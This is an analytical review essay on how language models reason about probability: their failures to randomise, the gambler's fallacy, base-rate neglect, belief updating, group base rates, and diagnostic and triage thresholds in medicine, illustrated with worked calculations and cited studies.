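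These models are now outdated, but newer ones still have trouble choosing at random. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the guard's habits should then succeed 75% of the time. In 1,024 separate requests, there was one server that Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never inspected, and an attacker who targeted it would succeed 99.9% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did no better.

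The gambler's fallacy cannot explain this, because each request was separate and the model had no past choices to balance. An error about the odds cannot explain it either, because the model's written reasoning described the required distribution correctly. Capable models could convert a random number between 0 and 1 into a correct draw when the prompt supplied one, but they lacked their own source of randomness. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) describes a similar gap between stating a coin's odds correctly and producing flips that match them.

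Part of the problem may come from later training. When asked for a random digit without reasoning first, Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on a single digit, while the version without that training gave no digit more than 14%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the gambler's fallacy when Gu and colleagues showed it all the digits it had already drawn. Its digits became much more evenly distributed overall, but it tended to move away from recent values. When it wrote a whole list at once, the values sometimes repeated in a cycle of ten. A model that tries to make its list look even will behave this way without treating past rolls of a real die as changing the odds of the next one. Testing for that would require showing the model rolls of a real die and asking about the next roll.

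### How a fair coin can appear to show the fallacy

A tester who checks for too much switching can also make a mistake. The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo pointed out a problem with an obvious test, in which the tester calculates the share of heads among the flips that come right after a head in each sequence, then averages these shares over all the sequences. For sequences of three fair coin flips, the average isn't one half, even though it seems it should be.

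| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | – | none |
| TTT | 0 | – | none |

All eight sequences of three flips are equally likely. In six of them, at least one flip follows a head, so we can calculate the share of those flips that land heads. The average of the six shares is (1 + ½ + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%. A researcher who expected 50% would wrongly conclude that this fair source avoids repeating heads.

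The coin is still fair, since four of the eight flips that follow a head in the whole table are heads. The average is biased because it gives every sequence the same weight, so the two heads that follow a head in HHH count no more than the one tail that follows a head in HTT. Pooling all the flips before dividing removes the bias here. For more complicated tests, a researcher can run the same calculation on simulated fair flips and compare the model's result with the simulated one instead of with 50%.

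A short record can hide a real hot hand. If a basketball player's short record shows the same success rate after hits as after misses, the player may well have had a hot hand, because a player with constant odds would tend to show a lower rate after hits.

The early findings about sequences do not depend on this mistake. Van Koevering and Kleinberg counted switches, and the expected number in eight fair flips really is 3.5. Bigelow and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's runs with those of a random process that had the same share of tails.

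### Bets after a streak

A bet is harder to interpret than a stated probability because it also depends on what the player wants. In a slot-machine experiment by Lee and colleagues, models that chose their own bets raised, on average, the share of their money at stake after both losing and winning streaks, at every streak length from one to five. The gambler's fallacy would explain only the increases after losses, and a belief in hot hands would explain only the increases after wins. The models also differed, with some raising their bets mainly after wins.

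A single bet is weak evidence of the odds a model assumes. In the earlier example, a model loses $10 of its $100 and then bets $20 of the remaining $90, or 22%. The machine pays three times the stake, so the Kelly stake is (3p − 1)/2 of the bettor's money, where p is the chance of winning. If the model follows the Kelly rule, a 22% stake implies that it estimates p at 48%, far above the true 30%. But a model trying to recover its $10 might make the same bet even if it correctly estimates the chance at 30%.

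In one answer, Claude-3.5-Haiku writes that three losses in a row suggest "a potential cold streak", and in another it draws the same conclusion from four. Both prompts stated that the chance of winning was 30%. At those odds, three given rounds are all losses 34% of the time, and four are all losses 24% of the time, so neither streak is a reason to doubt the stated odds. Unless Haiku doubted that the odds were fixed, it misread chance, at least in its written reasoning.

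The misreading may not have driven the bets. A player who thinks a win is due has a reason to bet more, while one who believes in a cold streak expects more losses and should bet less or leave. One of the word lists that Lee and colleagues used includes both "due" and "cold streak" under the gambler's fallacy, so a high count could come from either belief. The prompts could also have encouraged such talk, since a printed example includes the line "Currently 4 consecutive losses".

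Comparing the models' language gives a further reason to doubt that they went bankrupt because they misread streaks. Bankruptcies rose most in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the two models that mentioned patterns less often when they could choose their bets (excluding prompts that hinted at a pattern). If false beliefs about patterns had caused the bankruptcies, these two models should have shown the largest increase in such mentions. A false belief may still have driven particular bets, and a model can hold a belief that it doesn't write down.

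A cleaner experiment would tell the model that each round has a 30% chance of a win, regardless of earlier results. It would then show records with the same balance and numbers of wins and losses but in different orders, only some of which end in a losing streak. One copy of the model would state the chance of winning the next round, and another would place a bet. If the bets changed with the order while the stated chance stayed at 30%, the cause would more likely be a habit of betting after losses than a false belief about the odds. If both changed together, that would be much better evidence of the gambler's fallacy than the model's use of the word "streak" in an explanation.

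## Do models use base rates when they judge probabilities?

A witness's statement, a test result or a description of someone's hobbies can be evidence about an uncertain fact, but the probability of that fact also depends on the base rate. Psychologists used puzzles in the 1970s to show that people often give the base rate too little weight, and researchers now give the same puzzles to language models.

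### Taxicabs, lawyers and engineers

In the taxicab problem, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. Suppose 90% of the city's cabs are green and 10% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and this witness names the right colour 75% of the time, whichever colour the cab is. Among 1,000 such accidents, 100 involve a blue cab, and the witness calls 75 of those blue. The other 900 involve a green cab, and the witness wrongly calls 225 of those blue. Only 75 of the 300 reports of a blue cab are right, so the chance that the cab was blue is 25%, though many people would say 75%.

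The calculation is shorter in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then becomes:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Multiplying the 1:9 odds of a blue cab by 3 gives 3:9, which is again a probability of 25%.

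Another classic problem describes Jack, a married man of 45 who enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Kahneman and Tversky told some people that Jack came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. People gave nearly the same probability that Jack was an engineer in both versions. Neither version has a single right answer, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the description points to an engineer. But the starting odds are 7:3 in the first version and 3:7 in the second, so the final odds should be 49/9, or about 5.4, times as high in the first. Someone who says 90% in the first version should say about 62% in the second.

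### Reasoning or recall?

As with the old questions about the gambler's fallacy, a model may recall the answers to these puzzles. In the usual taxicab problem, 85% of the cabs are green and the rest are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab was blue, and the probability that it was blue is 41%. Changing the numbers prevents the model from reusing a recalled answer, although it may still recognise the puzzle and apply a memorised formula. Adding irrelevant details, such as the driver's age, tests whether it can pick out the figures that matter. The hardest version doesn't state the base rate, so the model has to infer that one is needed and then estimate it.

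*CogBias* cites two earlier papers on base-rate neglect. In the 2022 paper, models, like people, neglected base rates less when the problem gave counts instead of percentages. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do.

Recent models use base rates very well when the question states the numbers clearly. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote new scenarios with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. With a test that detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the correct probabilities that a flagged case is true are 8%, 50% and 79%. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and even the small Qwen3-8B all came close. Jhang also measured how the log odds of each model's answers changed with the log odds of the base rate. The slope is 1 for someone who follows Bayes'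 rule and 0 for someone who ignores the base rate, and every model's slope was near 1.

The answers were much worse in a small pilot that put the numbers into a story. GPT-4o-mini missed the right answer by 11 percentage points on average, and Qwen3-8B by 30, though these figures are rough because the pilot had only four problems. Qwen3-8B had handled the same kind of calculation when the numbers were laid out for it, so it probably had trouble finding the right figures in the text or recognising the kind of problem. GPT-4o-mini's average error rose to 19 points when the prompt asked for five weighted estimates instead of one.

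Models often make the mistake of answering with a percentage from the story, such as the test's 90% detection rate. In a later experiment, Jhang found that models copied less but were also less accurate when they had to answer on a smaller scale than 0 to 100. So a model that no longer copies the detection rate isn't necessarily using the base rate.

### Better beliefs, more human preferences

Bini and colleagues compared base-rate neglect with many other errors in models released between 2022 and 2024. They tested three models from each of four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta): a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. Each model answered each of 16 questions 100 times.

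Of the six questions about preferences, three tested parts of prospect theory, and the others tested narrow framing (judging a saving by the price of one item), dislike of unknown odds, and inconsistent impatience. The ten questions about beliefs covered base-rate neglect, the gambler's fallacy, overconfidence, confirmation bias, anchoring on an irrelevant number, neglect of sample size, and the conjunction fallacy. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make), or neither. The table shows the results for the large models.

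| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers | Belief questions with mostly rational answers | Rational answers to the lawyers and engineers puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 | 100% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks because Bini and colleagues put both versions of Jack's puzzle in the same prompt, which makes the change in the base rate hard to miss. They also don't say which pairs of answers they counted as rational, so a model that lowered its estimate too little in the second version might have passed. Claude 3 Opus's failure was unusual because only 10% of its answers were human-like and the rest were neither human-like nor rational.

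The conjunction fallacy is easy to confuse with base-rate neglect because its best-known test also describes a person. Linda is a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The correct answer doesn't depend on how common bank tellers are. All four large models got it right every time, though they may have recalled the answer. Jhang cites a 2026 comparison in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke the same rule, compared with 58.5% of people's.

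Across the four families, the large models were about 41 percentage points more likely than the older ones to answer belief questions rationally, and 24 points more likely than the smaller ones. But on preference questions, the large models were 23 points less likely than the older ones to answer rationally, and 33 points less likely than the smaller ones. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes preferences more human, while more data and computing power help models find the statistically correct answer, but they did not test either explanation.

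One of the preference questions gives the model $1,000 and then offers a choice between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. A second version gives it $2,000 and offers a choice between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the model chooses between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always took the sure amount in the first version and gambled in the second, as most people do. Llama 3 70B took the sure amount both times. Bini and colleagues count only Llama's pattern as rational. This is too strict, because someone who likes risk could consistently gamble both times, but switching between the two versions does violate expected utility theory.

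The trend in preferences may not have lasted. The 2025 reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested mostly chose by expected value, and their choices depended little on whether the sums were gains or losses.

Bini and colleagues also tested beliefs on data that no model could have memorised. They showed the models charts of 40 values, each equal to a fixed share of the previous value plus a random shock. If the share is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10, because the series tends to fall back towards its average of zero. People forecast too high a number here, a mistake that resembles base-rate neglect because it gives the latest observation too much weight compared with the long-run average. The smaller models made the same mistake. The large ones forecast the next value almost correctly but made the mistake when they forecast five steps ahead. Telling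 them the form of the process made their next-step forecasts worse.

In a second task, the models decided how much to invest based on stock price charts. People invest more when the most eye-catching parts of a chart show high returns. The large models were closer to this pattern than the smaller ones, but for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro the estimates still add up to a slightly negative effect of those returns on investment.

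Adding one sentence that told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers by only about 4 points on preferences and 3 on beliefs. Four-step instructions for calculating expected utility brought no further improvement on the prospect-theory questions. When the researchers instead added a summary of prospect theory and told the models to avoid the mistakes it describes, the share of rational answers to those questions fell by 29 points. Yechiam and Tarabeih similarly found that GPT-4o became more loss-averse after reading about human loss aversion.

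### How far does new evidence move a model?

A model can take the base rate into account and still respond too weakly to evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. In one example, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to William Shakespeare and Jane Austen after the text "My favourite author is". They then added the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" and measured how far the odds moved. They also measured how much higher a probability the model gave that sentence after one author's name than after the other's. Under Bayes' rule, this likelihood ratio should determine how far the odds move.

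Over 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the expected and actual movements ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. This correlation rose steadily with model size, and its own correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was 0.906. The 0.906 measures how closely consistency with Bayes' rule follows model size, not how consistent the models were.

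Updates can also be too small even when the correlation is high. A model that always moved half as far as it should would have a perfect correlation. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope, which should be 1 but was between 0.30 and 0.48. Suppose a model starts at 50% and sees evidence that favours Austen by 9 to 1. It should move to 90%, but with a slope of 0.48 it would only reach 74%.

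Some of this under-updating may come from the measurement. The probability of an exact sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, so the expected movement is a noisy estimate. Noise in that estimate flattens the slope even if the model updates perfectly. The slope was also flatter when the model assigned the added sentence a lower probability. The largest model had about 15 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading models.

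Under-updating and base-rate neglect sound like opposites, because the first clings to the starting belief and the second gives it too little weight. But they can occur together, as an extended version of Bayes' rule shows:

log(odds after) = a × log(odds before) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

Under Bayes' rule, a and b are both 1. Base-rate neglect means that a is too low, and under-updating means that b is too low. If both are 0.5, the answer to the taxicab problem above is 37%, which is higher than the correct 25% and so looks like base-rate neglect alone. If a is 0.75 and b is 0.5, the two errors cancel and the answer is exactly 25%.

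One correct answer therefore can't show that a model weighs both kinds of information properly. A tester has to vary the base rate and the strength of the evidence separately. Jhang's slope estimates a, which is close to 1 for recent models when the numbers are clear. Imran and colleagues' slope estimates b in older models given no numbers, so the two results are compatible.

Evidence can also reverse a model's opinion. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o propose hypotheses about real datasets, write programs to test them and read the results. The researchers asked it many times whether each hypothesis was true, before and after it saw the results, and looked for cases where its estimated belief crossed 50%. Their formula counts the earlier and later answers equally, so reversing a strong starting belief requires nearly unanimous answers the other way. If 27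 of 30 answers were "true" beforehand, the belief starts at 88% and falls to 50% only if at most three of the 30 later answers are "true".

The system found such reversals in datasets from biology, economics and other fields, and about two-thirds of them also surprised human experts. The reversals show that GPT-4o sometimes revises its initial judgments. But nobody knows the correct probabilities of these hypotheses, so we can't tell from the reversals whether the revisions were the right size.

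Models may get worse at updating their beliefs as evidence accumulates. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models repeatedly play a game against an opponent who chose between two actions with fixed probabilities, so every round was equally informative. They trained a simple statistical tool to estimate, from each model's internal activity, what the model had inferred about hidden facts such as the opponent's strategy. These estimates were usually more accurate than the model's own statements. However, the first and latest rounds influenced them more than other rounds did, and they drifted away from Bayes' rule as the game went on.

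The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The estimates only reconstruct what a model might be said to believe. The models also didn't make full use of this information. Sobotka and colleagues calculate that using it optimally would have increased the payoff in about 95% of games. The drift matters for an assistant that follows a case over weeks, but a test with a single piece of evidence would miss it.

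### The doctor and the nurse

Base rates are a more sensitive subject when they describe groups of people. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and that one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The prompt gave no base rate, so the models had to supply their own. GPT-4o typically put the chance that the man was the doctor at 73%, and Claude at 67%.

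The researchers then told the models that the man, or in other sessions the woman, had recently performed surgery, and asked them to estimate the chances again. The models also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The researchers compared each new estimate with the one implied by the model's own figures, and both models came fairly close. In 99–100% of sessions, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery, which implies that the person who had performed it must be the doctor. Claude gave 100% every time when it had estimated those shares first, but typically 95% when it had not.

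In a second experiment, the models made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and a "Person X" who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People in the original study gave median ratings of 3 to 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four scales and Claude's was 1. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models, like people, condemn others for a judgment that they make themselves.

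That conclusion doesn't quite follow from the models' own figures. Suppose 70% of the men and 30% of the women on the staff are doctors, the rest are nurses, and 30% of doctors perform surgery. If no nurses do, anyone who has performed surgery is a doctor, whether man or woman. Person X is then wrong, and "equally likely", the answer both models gave every time in a pilot study, is right. If 5% of nurses perform surgery, a man who has performed surgery has a 93% chance of being a doctor and a woman who has done so has a 72% chance, so Person X is right. The charge of hypocrisy therefore fits the human participants better, because many of them thought some nurses perform surgery.

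Another pilot study gives better evidence that Claude condemns others for judgments it makes itself. A man and a woman had each put out a fire, which doesn't prove that either is a firefighter, so the base rate still matters. Claude agreed in 61% of sessions that the man was more likely to be one. Yet when Person X said the same thing, Claude's average rating was only 2.4, so in many sessions it must have condemned a claim it had just accepted. Claude was also harsher than GPT-4o in a game about the doctor scenario, where each model could share up to 30 cents with Person X. Claude typically gave nothing to a Person X who thought the man more likely to be a doctor and 15 cents to one who thought the man and woman equally likely, whereas GPT-4o gave about the same to both. Newer models may behave differently, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025 and GPT-4o is older.

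A model is inconsistent if it makes an estimate and then rates the same estimate as inaccurate, whereas it can consistently call a statement accurate but unfair. A tester should therefore report accuracy and fairness ratings separately, and ask whether the model objects to the estimate itself or to what someone might do with it.

People can reasonably object to the use of an accurate base rate. At the hospital in the example, a robot that greeted every man as a doctor and every woman as a nurse would be right 70% of the time, but it would get every female doctor and every male nurse wrong when it could have read their name badges. The objection is stronger when the decision has lasting effects. If few women are surgeons because hospitals used to turn them away, using that base rate to choose whom to interview helps keep the number low. But few people mind a doctor considering a patient's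 age or sex when it leads to a better diagnosis.

Lending is a harder case, because using a group's default rate might help the lender but hurt applicants who would have repaid. United States law forbids lenders to use race, even if it would improve their predictions. Bini and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models showed strong racial bias in mortgage decisions, and prompts that demanded unbiased decisions reduced it. A lender couldn't defend such bias as accurate just by showing that default rates differ between groups. Much of that difference may disappear once the lender knows an applicant's income, debts and payment history, just as the difference between the man and the woman disappears if only doctors perform surgery.

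## Do models weigh prevalence and the cost of error in medical decisions?

A medical decision has two steps. The doctor first estimates the probability that the patient is ill, starting from the disease's base rate, which doctors call its prevalence. The doctor then treats the patient if that probability exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much the treatment helps people who are ill and how much it harms people who are not.

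### The treatment threshold

Suppose that treatment gives an ill patient a benefit B and does a healthy one a harm H, both compared with no treatment. If p is the probability of disease, the average gain from treating is pB − (1 − p)H, which is positive when:

p > H / (H + B)

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces this rule to a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. With a harm of 1 and a benefit of 9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Among 100 patients who each have a 10% chance of the disease, ten gain 9 and ninety lose 1, so the total benefit and total harm are both 90.

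Prevalence can determine which side of the threshold a patient falls on. In the earlier screening example, where 1 person in 1,000 had the disease, a positive result meant only a 2% chance of being ill, so the doctor should not treat on that result alone. If 1 in 100 had it, the same result would mean a 17% chance, and treatment would be worthwhile.

A risk-neutral doctor would treat someone who is probably healthy if missing the disease were bad enough, so doing this doesn't necessarily show risk aversion. Similarly, if missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, a risk-neutral doctor would send a patient to hospital when the probability of an emergency is above 1/11, or about 9%.

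### Estimates before and after a test

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on five short cases from an earlier survey of 553 clinicians, running each case 100 times. Four cases described patients, and the fifth was a purely statistical question. The table shows the median estimates next to reference figures from medical research.

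| Case | Reference, before test | GPT-4 | Clinicians | Reference, after positive test | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary infection | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| Statistical question | – | – | – | 2% | 2% | 95% |

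In every case, GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' both before testing and after a negative result, partly because its answers varied less. In the urinary infection case, its median estimate before the test was further from the truth than the clinicians', but its average error was 26 percentage points, compared with 32 for the clinicians.

GPT-4 did less well after positive results. It put the chance of cardiac ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle) at 3% before the test, which was about right, and at 69% afterwards. That increase requires a likelihood ratio of about 72, while the reference figures imply a ratio of only 2 or 3. GPT-4 either greatly overrated the test or gave the prevalence too little weight after a positive result. The urinary infection question described the patient as having an infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine and no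 symptoms. GPT-4 seems to have accepted the description, while some of the clinicians did not.

These errors change the decision only if they move the estimate across the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a doctor would treat the pneumonia patient whether the probability was 55% or 95%. In the heart case, an estimate of 69% instead of about 5% would reverse the decision.

An even older model, ChatGPT 3.5, made more probability errors when a question used medical terms. Weisenthal (2024), in *ChatGPT and post-test probability*, asked it to apply Bayes' rule to two pieces of evidence. When the question used the letters A, B and C, the model's main formula contained no probability errors in any of 20 conversations. When the letters were replaced with Covid, a positive test and a cough, half of the formulas left the cough out of the test's detection rate, although rapid tests detect more infections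 in people with symptoms.

### Why the probability of a word is not the probability of a disease

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, asked Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B "Does the patient have sepsis? A. Yes B. No" and treated the probability that the next word was "A" as the probability of sepsis. They used the records of 660 hospital patients, 43% of whom had sepsis, and also asked about irregular heartbeat and heart failure, which were less common. On average, a patient with the condition got a higher probability than a patient without it about half the time, no better than chance. All the probabilities lay between 32.3% and 33.7%. Asking the models to state a percentage worked no better.

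The method fails because the model is trained to predict how text continues. The probability it gives "A" depends on the patient, but also on the wording of the question and how often "A" is the answer in similar texts. This training doesn't tie that probability to the share of similar patients who have sepsis.

The models picked up useful information about the patients. When Gao and colleagues trained a standard statistical classifier on the models' internal activity, it predicted sepsis almost as well as one trained on the original records, but getting a meaningful number from the models themselves was difficult.

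Newer models give more useful probabilities. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 patients, including whether to test the patient for chronic kidney disease. They did the same with two non-medical subjects. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers together did. So the stated probability is a good guide to what these models will do, though it may be wrong about the patient.

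### Prevalence in the clinic and in print

Prevalence depends on the clinical setting, which a prompt can describe. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) gave 322 cases from a quiz for radiologists to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model read each patient's history and a written description of the images, then named its first choice of diagnosis and two alternatives. With a neutral prompt, the right diagnosis was among the three in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the prompt described the cases as quiz cases, in which rare diseases and unusual presentations are more likely, and fell to 59.9% when the prompt described a patient at a primary care clinic.

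Both changes go in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts. The lower score doesn't count against the model, because common diseases are more likely in primary care and the prompt was misleading. But the model gave no probabilities, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it adjusted by the right amount. The quiz prompt raised first-choice accuracy only from 57.8% to 60.2%, which could be chance.

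Without such hints, a model has to get its idea of prevalence from its training text, where a disease is as common as people's writing about it. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, tested how far such counts can go on 719 exam questions, each with five possible diagnoses. They had GPT-4o pick out five clues from each question, such as "drooping eyelid". They then counted how often each diagnosis d appeared in a large body of text, C(d), and how often it appeared near each clue x, C(d, x). The score for a diagnosis was:

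score(d) = C(d) × [C(d, x₁) / C(d)] × … × [C(d, x₅) / C(d)]

This formula applies Bayes' rule to counts from text instead of patient data. C(d) stands in for prevalence, and each fraction for the share of patients with the disease who have that symptom. The formula treats the clues as independent once the diagnosis is known. The diagnosis with the highest score was correct 46.7% of the time, compared with 44.1% for OLMo 7B, a small model trained on the same text, and 20% for guessing. With counts from a second body of text, the formula was correct 44.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for the older LLaMA 65B.

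The models may not diagnose by counting, even though their accuracy is similar to that of counting. Counting and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of questions, not much more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. A simple combination of counting and LLaMA reached 50.8% accuracy, so each method got questions right that the other missed.

If text does shape a model's estimates of prevalence, published case reports could distort them. Doctors tend to write up unusual patients, so rare diseases probably make up a larger share of the medical literature than of actual cases. A model might then overestimate how common rare diseases are and recommend needless tests. None of these experiments measures this directly, and one result seems to contradict it. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that leaves the probability calculation to separate software. Its comparison across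 49 diseases found that GPT-5.4 working alone did much worse on the rarest third, which the paper attributes to how seldom those diseases appear in text.

A model could overestimate the probability of rare diseases and still often miss them. Suppose one disease is 1,000 times as common as another but appears in medical text only ten times as often. A model that used text counts as prevalence would make the rare disease 100 times too likely relative to the common one. It would still choose the common one when the symptoms fitted both equally well, so it would miss many of the rare cases in an exam. Even a perfect Bayesian would do worse on rare diseases, because ambiguous symptoms usually come from the more common disease. A better test than an exam would compare a model's probabilities with the final diagnoses of everyone who came to a clinic over some period.

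### Too much urgency or too little?

The best-known recent finding is about missed emergencies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how OpenAI's consumer health service handles triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. The researchers wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to get 960 prompts. The service had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department at once. Among the cases with a single correct answer, it gave too little urgency to 52% of the emergencies and too much to 65% of the cases where the patient could have stayed at home.

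The two figures are compatible because an emergency can only be given too little urgency and a minor complaint only too much, so any inaccuracy will produce both kinds of error. Some of the excess urgency was also sensible, because a visit is worth more when it is the only way to get a test. With no test results, the service sent a patient with a sore throat to a doctor in 81% of answers, but it never did so when the prompt included a negative test for a bacterial infection. The study counted staying at home as the correct answer in both cases.

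The 52% comes from just four cases, which describe two patients, each with and without test results. One had an asthma attack, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. On a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the service made no such errors in 128 answers.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four emergency cases, the models recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17% of answers with the original prompt. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely, but fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same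 messages with a single letter. Most of the free answers counted as errors told the patient to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood reading was high. The judges had to score this advice as "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who checked a sample of the answers disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. The error rate therefore depends considerably on the answer format and on who sets the standard.

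Other recent tests find errors in both directions. *ALLMTS* (2026) re-ran two earlier triage methods on GPT-5.2 with 50 scenarios. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems.

| Test | Model | Too little urgency | Too much urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scenarios, four-level scale | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 20% |
| 50 scenarios, five-level scale | GPT-5.2 | 18% | 24% |
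| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* gives no sign of general over-caution, since two of the three chatbots underestimated urgency more often than they overestimated it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates of 2–17% for underestimating urgency and 8–29% for overestimating it across several kinds of AI tool.

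The share of a model's referrals that are correct depends on how common emergencies are. Suppose a model catches every emergency and wrongly refers 12% of other patients. If half of the test cases are emergencies, 89% of its referrals are correct, but fewer than 8% are correct if only 1 in 100 users has an emergency.

### An inflated probability or a low threshold?

Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of an emergency and the right threshold for referral is 10%, so the patient can stay at home. One model refers the patient because it puts the chance at 15%. Another correctly puts it at 5% but refers anyone above 3%. Both give the same advice, but the first model has a wrong belief about the patient's risk, while the second has an unsuitable preference about how much risk to accept.

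In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models for probability estimates and recommendations in separate requests. In one request, the model estimated the probability that a patient from the ChatGPT Health study needed emergency care. In another, which did not include that estimate, it made a recommendation. The researchers then found the probability threshold that best explained each model's recommendations, given its own estimates. A threshold t implies that the model treats a missed emergency as (1 − t)/t times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

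When the prompt did not say how bad each type of error was, all six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, gave more weight to missed emergencies than to unnecessary referrals. The size of this difference varied widely between models and with how long they reasoned. Low thresholds therefore contribute to cautious referral. But most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often such patients needed emergency care. This makes the thresholds harder to interpret as well. A model that refers patients above 30% seems to count a missed emergency as 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. But if just 10% of the patients it rates at 30% are emergencies, it is acting as though a missed emergency were 9 times as bad.

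Yamin and colleagues attribute much of ChatGPT Health's failure to an unsuitable referral threshold. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, ranked patients well, giving an emergency a higher probability than a non-emergency at least 95% of the time. When the prompt said that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A lower threshold would normally increase unnecessary referrals, so something else must have improved. The researchers acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than any single threshold would predict. They also could not test the service itself, which had changed by then.

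Dentistry offers a clearer example of an error that a higher referral threshold can't explain. *Dental-TriageBench* (2026) found that models missed many more necessary referrals than dentists did, but didn't make correspondingly fewer unnecessary ones. A higher threshold alone would have reduced both.

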